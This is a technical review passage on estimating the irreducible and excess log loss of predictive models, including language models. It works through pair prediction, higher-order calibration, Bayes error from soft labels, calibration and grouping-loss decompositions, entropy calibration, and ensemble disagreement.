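In the example, the bounds are 0.08 and 0.19 nats, and the true excess is 0.116. The upper bound is especially useful because it can support a claim of near-optimality without any assumption about the source's probabilities, but it works badly for very confident models. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to "yes" and both annotators answer "yes", that one item adds about 1,000 to the sum before averaging.

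### Predicting pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as an additional input. The two answers are independent given the question, so the first can't improve a perfect prediction of the second. If it does help, the model was missing something about the question.

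Suppose a model can't distinguish two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. It gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. After heads, the coin is probably the first one, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 82%. For a coin that the model knows to be fair, the chance would stay at 50%. Johnson and colleagues turn this rise into an estimate of the model's squared error:

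P(answer) × (P(same answer again) − P(answer)) = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

This is the square of 0.4, the distance between 50% and each coin's true probability. They prove that the two are equal on average if the pair predictions are calibrated.

Even without calibration, the improvement in log loss from seeing the first answer is a lower bound on the original excess, because a predictor that has seen that answer still can't have an expected loss below the floor. With the coins, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.471 nats, an improvement of 0.222, while the true excess is 0.368. But a model that doesn't improve may be bad at using the first answer. To guard against this, Johnson and colleagues use the products from held-out pairs to widen the model's error estimates. For yes-or-no answers, this gives valid confidence intervals for the true probabilities, whatever the source.

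One test of the method used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The aim was to predict what share of people chose each label. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares the estimated squared error with the actual one, both summed over classes.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
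|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Variation among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating every label as certain | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The best pair model picked the original CIFAR-10 label 94.9% of the time, but the KL divergence from the annotators' labels to its predictions was 0.15. Another study reported an average entropy of 0.17 for those labels. If both figures are in nats, nearly half of the model's log loss was excess.

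Whole sentences are harder. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They divided the probability the model gave each statement as a first answer by the probability it gave the same statement as a second answer, after seeing it as the first. If the model's predictions of answer pairs are calibrated, this ratio never exceeds 1, and one minus the ratio is an upper limit on how often the model's statements are false. The limit usually held in the test, but for a few malformed statements the ratio was 10,000 or more.

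### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses more labels per input to estimate the floor and the excess for log loss. Its predictor gives each input a *mixture*, a weighted set of possible outcome distributions.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. Perhaps every scan with that prediction is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. The right mixture over the scans' true probabilities puts all its weight on 50% in the first case, and equal weight on 0% and 100% in the second. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these cases. Two doctors labeling each scan would disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

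A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur as often as the mixture's weights say. Ahdritz and colleagues prove two things about each such group of inputs:

- The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture equals the average true entropy, which is the group's floor.
- The entropy of the mean prediction minus that average equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to the mean prediction, which is the excess.

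The guarantee requires no assumption about the source, but it gives averages for a group, so it doesn't show which scans in the group are ambiguous.

Exact higher-order calibration would take unlimited labels. With k labels per input, researchers can check only whether sets of k labels occur as often as predicted. A predictor that passes this check exactly can still differ from full higher-order calibration by up to (number of classes)/(2√k), on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input for two classes and 2,500 for ten.

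Estimating the irreducible loss alone can take fewer labels per input, and two are enough for squared error. For the log loss of yes-or-no outcomes, the number of labels that guarantees an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^1.39, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes about 24 times as many. The predictions about sets of labels must also become exponentially more accurate as the number of labels per input grows.

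The number of inputs matters too. With two classes and ten labels per input, the theorem shows that about 8,500 inputs per group are enough to learn the frequencies of label sets to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With ten classes, the figure is about 51 million. These figures hold for any source, and real data may need far fewer inputs. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues sorted images into at most 100 groups by the class the model rated most likely and its confidence, and learned the mixtures from half of the images. On the other half, the entropy estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two labels helped considerably.

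The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People recognised these objects easily, so a better model could too. The images with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

### The lowest possible classification error

If an item belongs to one of two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the best guess is the more probable class, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over items. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it from *soft labels*, such as the fraction of annotators who chose each class. The calculation uses neither a model nor the items themselves. If the soft labels were exact, 10,000 of them would put the estimate within 0.7 percentage points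 of the true Bayes error with 95% confidence.

With few annotators, the estimate is too low. If two annotators label an image and each is equally likely to choose either of two labels, they agree half the time, and the estimate for that image is then zero. When they disagree it is 50%, so it averages 25% instead of the correct 50%.

Ishida and colleagues collected repeated labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and grouped its ten categories into two classes. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%. A fairly simple network had an error of 3.85% when scored against randomly chosen annotators' labels, so only about a tenth of its error was avoidable. A Bayes error of 3.48% only narrows the log-loss floor to between 0.07 and 0.22 bits.

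On CIFAR-10, with the categories again combined into two classes, the Bayes error estimated from CIFAR-10H was higher than the error of an existing model. The model, an image-recognition network called a Vision Transformer, misclassified only five of the 10,000 test images (0.05%). This would be impossible if both figures referred to the same labels. But the original labels came from the search terms used to find full-size photographs, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only versions shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. When the model was tested against randomly chosen CIFAR-10H labels, its error was equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. It was therefore nearly optimal at predicting the annotators' labels, and it predicted the original labels even more accurately, leaving newer models almost no room to improve on them.

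Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, correct for this mismatch with one original label per image:

1. Sort the images by the fraction of annotators who chose "animal".
2. Fit a curve to the original labels that never falls as this fraction rises.
3. Use the height of the curve as p for each image, and average min(p, 1 − p).

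This estimate converges to the Bayes error if the annotators' fractions put the images in the right order. If most annotators call a blurred aeroplane a bird, the order is wrong, and the estimate converges to the lowest error achievable from the fractions alone. A predictor that sees the images may do better. Ishida and colleagues estimated that the Bayes error of predicting acceptance at a machine learning conference from reviewers' average scores was between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year, but someone who read the reviews might likewise do better.

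Ushio and colleagues also show that the bias from having only 50 labels per image is at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas earlier theory gave an upper limit of 56. However, they assume that the Bayes error is no higher than the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error on the original labels. That assumption is doubtful for the annotators' labels. If the Bayes error could be as high as 1%, their formula would give an upper limit of 1.4 points.

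Adding label noise can reveal a bad estimator even when nobody knows the true Bayes error. If researchers replace half the labels with coin flips, the Bayes error becomes 25% plus half its original value. The original value can't exceed the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error rate, so the new value must be between 25% and 25.025%. Across many noise levels, the corrected estimates for CIFAR-10 missed the allowed range by an average of 0.31 percentage points. That is about six times the Vision Transformer's error rate, so the method can't show whether the model's five remaining mistakes were avoidable.

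When one class is rare, the ordinary error rate is a poor measure because always guessing the common class scores well. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends both the estimator and the noise test to the balanced error rate, which averages the two classes' error rates. On artificial data where one class made up 20% of cases, the corrected estimates were close to the true optimum, while those from distorted soft labels were far off.

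### When people disagree about language

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples in the ChaosNLI dataset. For most examples, annotators decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. One text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises. Fifty annotators thought it followed that the person "is falling to safety", and the other fifty thought this neither followed from nor contradicted the text.

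Two of the three parts contain only examples on which the original five annotators had split three to two or worse, so their average entropy overstates the irreducible loss for the full benchmarks. In one of these two parts, the average entropy was more than twice as high as in a small sample on which the original five had agreed.

Relabelling also shows the limits of measuring accuracy against the old labels. In the MNLI benchmark, the new majority label differed from the old one on 32% of the relabelled examples. These disagreements make up about 5% of the development set, so a model that always gave the new majority label would score at most about 95% on the old labels. A much higher score would suggest contamination or a difference between the two groups of annotators.

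The models of 2020 were almost perfect on examples with high annotator agreement and barely better than chance on those with low agreement. A perfect predictor could still name the majority answer to a 60–40 question, so the low scores don't show that those models had reached the irreducible loss. Nie and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities poorly matched the frequencies of the annotators' answers, which is direct evidence of excess loss. More recent work, such as *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), uses ChaosNLI for the same comparison.

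### Are the annotators draws from the right distribution?

All these methods assume that the labels for an item are independent draws from the distribution the model is meant to predict. If annotators copy each other, they agree too often and the estimated irreducible loss is too low. The products used to measure excess loss are then too high, because both labels differ from the prediction in the same direction.

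Careless mistakes raise the estimated floor. Nie and colleagues screened their workers and kept testing them on examples with over 95% agreement, where accuracy levelled off at around 92%. If workers independently make mistakes 8% of the time on yes-or-no questions with certain answers, two workers will disagree on about 15% of the questions, and the formula will give a floor of at least 0.29 bits when the true floor is zero. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the mistakes keep occurring at the same rate. If the task is to predict which button a worker will press, however, those mistakes are part of the outcome and should count toward the floor.

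Annotators can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined 450 ChaosNLI examples and found that some had one clear answer while others clearly divided people. Some of this disagreement may be predictable if we know who is answering. If half the annotators always say yes to a certain kind of question and half always say no, the irreducible loss on those questions is 1 bit per answer for a model that isn't given the annotator's identity, and zero for one that is.

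Doctors may disagree about whether a patient will recover, but we observe only one outcome. The doctors' disagreement measures the uncertainty in what a doctor will say, which may be much larger or smaller than the uncertainty in whether the patient will recover.

### Can anyone repeat a sentence?

In ordinary text, a long context almost never appears twice with independent continuations. At 0.7 bits per character, a typical passage of 100 characters has a probability of about one in 10²¹, so the chance of finding it again in ten trillion characters of text is roughly one in a hundred million. The long passages that do recur are mostly quotations, standard legal wording and copied pages. Their continuations agree because somebody copied them, so treating them as independent draws would make the estimate of irreducible loss far too low.

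Cloze studies create the repetition by showing many readers the same opening and asking each for the next word. The chance that two readers give the same word sets a lower bound on the entropy of their answers. If two readers match 40% of the time, the entropy is at least log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits per word.

Readers' answers may not reflect the distribution of the author's next word. If they were draws from that distribution, a reader would match the author as often as they matched another reader. A lower rate of matches with the author would show that the answers are not such draws, perhaps because readers give the most obvious word while authors often choose a less obvious one. Equal rates would not prove that they are, because the rates can also be equal when readers know little about the topic and their answers vary more than a well-informed predictor's would.

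Cloze answers are safer as an upper bound on the floor, because the readers' answer frequencies, with a little probability set aside for words nobody gave, are themselves a predictor. If this predictor has a lower loss than a language model on the same passages, the difference is a lower bound on the model's excess loss. Asking forty readers at each of 10,000 points in a text would require 400,000 answers, slightly fewer than the 464,500 labels that Nie and colleagues collected in about a month.

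## What does good calibration leave unmeasured?

A calibration test checks whether events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. It needs only one outcome per case, so it works on data where nobody can collect repeated labels. But cases with the same forecast can have very different true probabilities, and a calibration test checks only their average.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

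A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a loss. It is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The absolute difference is not proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast q has an expected absolute error of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the forecast is 100%.

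We can split the expected loss under any strictly proper scoring rule into three parts. For log loss, we define these parts using p, the true distribution given the whole input; q, the forecast; and c, the distribution of outcomes among all cases with forecast q.

1. Suppose someone sees the forecast but not the input. Their best prediction is c. Treating the forecast as the only input, the expected loss of q is the average of KL(c ‖ q) plus the average entropy of c.
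2. The average entropy of c is also the expected loss of someone who always predicts c. With the whole input, this loss splits into the average of KL(p ‖ c) plus the average entropy of p.
3. Putting the two together gives

expected loss = average KL(c ‖ q) + average KL(p ‖ c) + H(Y | X)

The first term is the *calibration error*, the second is the *grouping loss*, and the third is the irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when a predictor gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. Excess loss is the sum of the first two terms. The last two add up to the *refinement error*, which is the loss that would remain if the predictor were perfectly calibrated.

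Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1973) developed early versions of the decomposition for the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg covered all proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the result to any finite number of outcomes. Kull and Flach separated the grouping loss from the irreducible loss in 2015.

### The forecaster who always says 50%

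*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The answer is "yes" with probability 90% in one kind and 10% in the other. The table shows three forecasters' losses in nats.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
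| Always 70% | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.780 |
| 98% for one kind, 2% for the other | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.409 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half of all answers are "yes", but more than half of its loss is excess. The third is overconfident and would fail a calibration test, yet its loss is much lower than the first's.

No calibration test can detect the missing 0.368 nats, because these tests use only the forecasts and the outcomes. The first forecaster always says 50%, and the answer is "yes" half the time, so the record looks exactly like that of someone who perfectly predicts a fair coin. Similarly, every calibrated predictor's record looks like that of a perfect predictor on some other source, one where the true probabilities equal the forecasts. Collecting more forecasts and outcomes doesn't help, because detecting grouping loss requires either the inputs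 or repeated labels.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for log loss, the grouping loss is the mutual information between the input and the outcome, given the forecast. This is the information about the outcome that the input contains beyond what is already in the forecast.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual method sorts forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the outcome. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. Chance makes it positive even for a perfect forecaster. If a bin has 100 cases, each with a true probability of 50%, the gap will average about 4 percentage points. Wide bins can hide errors, because forecasts that are too high can cancel others that are too low. With many possible outcomes there are too many bins to fill, so researchers often check only the outcome that the model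 rates most likely. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that most common measures are only lower bounds on the calibration error in the decomposition, so a value of zero does not prove calibration.

Another approach is to recalibrate the predictor and measure how much its loss falls. A *recalibration function* changes each forecast using only the forecast itself. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove that the calibration error equals the reduction in expected loss from the best such function. A common choice is *temperature scaling*, which raises all the predicted probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. For the overconfident forecaster in the table, a power of about 0.565 turns 98% into 90% and 2% into 10%, which reduces the loss to the irreducible loss. Temperature scaling can't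 change the forecasts of the forecaster who always says 50%.

Researchers fit the recalibration function on one part of the held-out data and measure how much it reduces the loss on another. Apart from sampling error, this reduction is a lower bound on the model's excess loss, even if the function is poor. The recalibrated model is also a predictor, so its expected loss can't be below the irreducible loss.

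The bound can be loose even for the calibration error alone. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V-ECE* on hundreds of real classifiers. They kept the classifiers' forecasts but drew new labels from known probabilities, so they could calculate the true calibration error. Their best general method typically recovered only 37% of the squared calibration error with two classes and 30% with more. It recovered 84% and 72% of the absolute error, which is easier to estimate because the recalibration function only has to move each forecast in the right direction. They did not test log loss, but in theory it should show the same kind of shortfall as squared error. Many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, which made the remaining error harder to recover.

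Recalibrating a language model usually lowers its loss very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that it lowered the log loss of 45 public models by less than 0.34%, which would be at most about 0.002 nats per byte for a model with a loss of 0.617. But comparison with a stronger model showed that the models with that loss in their study had an excess loss of at least 0.283 nats per byte.

### Refine first, calibrate later

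Calibration error is easy to remove after training, but grouping loss is not, because no function of the forecast can separate cases with the same forecast. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues use this difference to improve training.

Developers often train a classifier for many passes through the data, then keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different points in training. Once a network has learned to separate the classes in its training data, further training makes it overconfident on new data, though it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart there. The version with the lowest total loss then minimises neither error.

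One proposal is to apply temperature scaling to each version of the model and keep the one with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In tests with two kinds of image network on three datasets, this led to a lower final loss than choosing the version with the lowest validation loss before scaling and then scaling it. It also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a test on tabular data. Results on small datasets were noisier.

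When measured on fresh data, the loss after recalibration is also a tighter upper bound on the irreducible loss than the original loss, but it still includes all the grouping loss.

### Finding groups within a forecast

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a lower bound on the grouping loss itself. Suppose a model gives many cases a forecast of 70%, and 70% of them turn out to be "yes". If the inputs let us divide these cases into two equal groups with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the model has missed a difference between them. The grouping loss at this forecast is then at least 0.024 nats. The method works as follows:

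1. Sort the held-out cases into bins by forecast.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to fit a decision tree, which divides cases into regions by asking questions about their features.
3. Calculate the frequency of the outcome in each region, using the other half.
4. Measure how much the regions' frequencies vary around the bin's overall frequency.
5. Subtract the variation expected from sampling error, and the variation that arises because forecasts within a bin are not all equal.

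The corrections matter because, with 30 cases per region and a true probability of 70% everywhere, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 0.007, close to the 0.01 in the example.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 existing image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On a separate set of images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, most had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. One network, ConvNeXt, had more grouping loss than calibration error. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers detected little or no grouping loss.

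The results for text were similar. BART, a language model fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers, showed grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on, but there was no evidence of any on the original five. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the approach to models that generate answers. Such a model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for certain types of question.

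A result near zero does not show that the grouping loss is small. In the 70% example, the answers within each group might be fully predictable from some feature the tree did not use, which would make the grouping loss 0.611 nats, about 25 times the bound. The tree also could not use anything the network had already discarded, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave it the values in the network's second-to-last layer instead of the original images.

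### Why a model's entropy can match its loss

Comparing a model's log loss with the average entropy of its own predictions, as Scheibner and colleagues did, also doesn't show how close the model is to optimal, because the two are equal for any calibrated model. Among all cases where a calibrated model forecasts q, the outcomes follow q, so the average loss on those cases is the entropy of q. For the forecaster who always says 50%, both are 0.693 nats, more than twice the floor.

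A model can even pass this check without being calibrated. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, but a forecaster says 80% and 20%. Every forecast is ten percentage points too high. The expected loss is higher than the forecast's entropy on the first kind of day and lower by the same amount on the second, so loss and entropy both average 0.500 nats.

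Temperature scaling explains what the check does measure. If we raise a model's probabilities to the power β and rescale them, the slope of the expected loss at β = 1 is

loss − average entropy

The loss is a convex function of β, so a slope of zero means no other β would lower it. A match between entropy and loss therefore shows only that temperature scaling can't improve the model. In the rain example, temperature scaling can't help, but lowering every forecast by ten points would remove all the excess loss.

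The results from Scheibner and colleagues show that passing the check indicates little about a model's quality. The model with the highest loss passed. Only Qwen3 failed, with entropy consistently lower than its loss, although it was among the three models with the lowest loss at long contexts.

### Entropy over long generations

A harder version of the check uses text that the model generates. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as *entropy calibrated* if its entropy over text it generates equals its log loss on human text. The simpler check uses only human text as context, but here each new token also depends on tokens the model has already written, so small errors can build up.

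The experiments covered four families of models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. This gap between entropy and loss is evidence of excess loss, because a perfect predictor's text would have the same distribution as human text and so would show no gap.

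Scale helped little on ordinary text. For the newer model families, the gap on articles and stories shrank roughly as N^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a gap only about 26% smaller. On code, the exponent was about −0.35, so the same increase in size shrank the gap by about 55%.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model that goes off course whenever it produces a word it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the j-th most common word scales as 1/j^α, the chance of this after m training words scales as m^(1/α − 1). α is about 1.5 for code and 1.1 for stories, which gives exponents of −0.33 and −0.10. These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

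A model without a gap is not necessarily near-optimal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), which introduced the problem, notes that a model that ignores context shows no such rise in entropy. Developers can also lower the entropy by making a model favour its most probable tokens, but Cao and colleagues found that this raised the log loss. They prove that a procedure could close the gap without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's probability for the expected entropy of the text that would follow. The procedure assumes that another model can learn to predict this entropy accurately, and it is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every position.

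### Does post-training harm calibration?

*Post-training* turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages train the model on people's preferences or reward it for correct answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy among these models, so a model that got few answers right could be as well calibrated as one that got most right.

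Their theory explains why. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its loss. Ordinary training should find such simple adjustments, provided the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer. The theory does not require the model to be near the global optimum.

Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made calibration much worse. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even for base models. They were underconfident on easier problems, where their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

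*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' random choices were from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the OLMo-2 family, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning increased the distance almost as much as preference training did, unlike in the Mistral comparison. However, the two tests measure different abilities, and the base models were also unreliable at this one.

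Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user provides it. The paper also attributes overconfidence to benchmarks that reward guessing by scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

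Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning also raised the log loss on human text. The increase could be calibration error, grouping loss or both. Recalibrating the tuned model on held-out text would show how much of it is easy to reverse, but any increase that remained could still come from a poor recalibration function rather than grouping loss.

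## Does disagreement between models measure excess loss?

When two models give the same event different probabilities, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore proves that some excess loss exists, and it can be measured without outcomes or repeated labels. The amount of disagreement measures the excess only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, though researchers often use it as a measure.

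### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Take a set of possible models, each weighted by its probability given the data. Their weighted average is the posterior predictive, and its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + mutual information between model and outcome

The first part is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was true. People read it as aleatoric uncertainty, and so as an estimate of the irreducible loss. The mutual information is how much knowing the true model would reduce the uncertainty on average. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, and people read it as epistemic uncertainty, and so as an estimate of the excess loss.

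For large language models, a full posterior over the parameters "remains out of reach in realistic systems", according to Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Researchers usually train several networks from different random starting points instead and give each one equal weight. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses the identity in this form. If the members of the ensemble predict q₁ to q_S and their average is q̄, then

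H(q̄) = average of H(qₛ) + average of KL(qₛ ‖ q̄)

Suppose one member gives a 90% chance of rain and the other gives 50%. The average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.509, so the disagreement is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats. The table compares this disagreement with the members' average excess loss for different true chances of rain, and adds two cases in which the members agree.

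| True chance of rain | Forecasts | Disagreement | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% and 50% | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| 10% | 90% and 50% | 0.102 | 1.063 |
| 30% | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.116 |

Disagreement is a good estimate of excess loss in the first row, where the members err in opposite directions. In the last row, both members make the same mistake, so the disagreement is zero. The identity then gives an aleatoric term of 0.611 nats, the entire entropy, although the true irreducible loss is 0.325 nats.

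### When the Bayesian identity is exact

Xu and Raginsky's result that the mutual information equals the excess loss holds only if the true parameters are drawn at random from the prior, the data come from the model with those parameters, and the predictor is the exact posterior predictive.

They also bound how large the excess can be. On average, each new outcome reveals no more about the parameters than the one before. The information in the next outcome is therefore at most the average over the n outcomes already seen:

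minimum excess ≤ (information about the parameters in n outcomes) / n

For the coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first toss gives 0.193 nats of information about the bias. The excess after that toss can be at most 0.193 nats, and is actually 0.137. Xu and Raginsky left lower bounds on the minimum excess as an open problem, which *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) addresses.

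These results apply to an ideal learner whose set of models includes the truth. A Bayesian forecaster might have the barometer from the first section but assume that every day has the same chance of rain. After 10,000 days, half of them wet, the forecaster is almost sure that this chance is close to 50%. The mutual information is about 0.00005 nats, but using the barometer would lower the loss by 0.368 nats. More data would shrink the mutual information further but would not change the 0.368 nats.

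### Predicting the loss with a second model

*DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, is a response to this problem. It points out that if all the networks in an ensemble fail in the same systematic way, their disagreement does not capture the failure. Its alternative has three steps:

1. Run the trained model on held-out cases and record its loss on each one.
2. Train a second model to predict this loss from the input.
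3. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty at that input.

In one illustration, a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves, has data only at the two ends of a range. Its error band in the middle is much too narrow to contain the true curve. A second model trained on the first model's errors gives larger and more reasonable values there.

The hard part of measuring excess loss is finding the floor to subtract. For the two forecasters who say 30% where it rains on 10% of days, the recorded losses average 0.441 nats. Subtracting the floor of 0.325 gives the correct excess of 0.116, but the floor must be obtained separately. The paper considers three cases. If researchers know that the outcome contains no randomness, they can subtract zero. If they can repeat a measurement on the same input, as biologists do with assays, the variance of the results gives the aleatoric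 part for squared error. Otherwise, they can still subtract zero, but the result is only an upper bound on the excess.

That upper bound can be good enough for ranking inputs when the noise is about the same for all of them. Noise varies across text, so ranking by predicted loss alone would put random passwords near the top.

### Training a network to output its own uncertainty

Ensembles take a lot of compute, so several research groups have trained a single network to output a whole distribution over possible probabilities. A wide distribution is supposed to mean that the network has learned too little, and a narrow one that it has learned enough. These networks are trained on ordinary data, with one outcome for each input. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the losses proposed for this purpose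 do not favour distributions whose width accurately reflects how much the network has learned.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 70% of its tosses. One network assigns half its probability to a bias of 50% and half to a bias of 90%. Another assigns all its probability to 70%. A common training loss averages the log loss over these probabilities, giving 0.729 nats for the first network and 0.611 for the second. Log loss is convex, so moving all the probability to the mean never raises the loss. The best-scoring network therefore expresses no uncertainty about the bias, however few tosses it was trained on.

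The usual fix is to penalize the network for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that a weak penalty doesn't remove the false certainty, while a strong one prevents the network from converging on the truth, however much data it gets. Their proofs may not rule out an intermediate penalty that avoids both problems, but the reported uncertainty would still depend on the penalty strength somebody chose.

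They simulated this with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, using the squared-error version of the loss. They measured the width of the reported distribution in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After 100,000 tosses, the widths were as follows.

| Penalty strength | Fair coin | 5% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
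| 10 | 4.87 | 4.85 |

The answer depended almost entirely on the penalty and hardly at all on the coin. The coin should have mattered, because the same number of tosses gives a more precise estimate of a 5% chance than of a 50% chance. An exact Bayesian calculation from a uniform prior gives about 2.7 bits for the fair coin and 1.5 bits for the 5% coin.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the negative result to scoring rules of this kind in general, and finds that none gives a learner an incentive to report its true beliefs. The problem arises because there is only a single outcome to score. Johnson and colleagues avoided it by training on pairs of answers.

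### How much of the excess does an ensemble reveal?

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported how much of language models' excess loss shows up as disagreement. They combine the members' predictions into one predictor, called the pool, and split the members' average excess into two parts:

average member loss − floor = (average member loss − pool's loss) + (pool's loss − floor)

The first bracket is the *spread*, called the visible part because an ensemble reveals it. The second is the invisible part, which includes every error the members share, such as errors that occur because all the members are too small.

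Their main version of the pool averages the members' log probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. The spread then depends only on the predictions. For two members q₁ and q₂, it is

spread = −ln Σ √(q₁(y) q₂(y))

With forecasts of 90% and 50%, the sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894, so the spread is 0.112 nats. The pool's own excess is never negative, so the members' average excess must be at least 0.112 whatever the true chance of rain. The spread doesn't set an upper limit. In the first table, the average excess was 0.118 in one case and 1.063 in the other.

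A small ensemble shows less variation than a large one would. To compensate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. This doubles the spread for two members and raises it by half for three. The correction is only approximate when the members are not independent samples.

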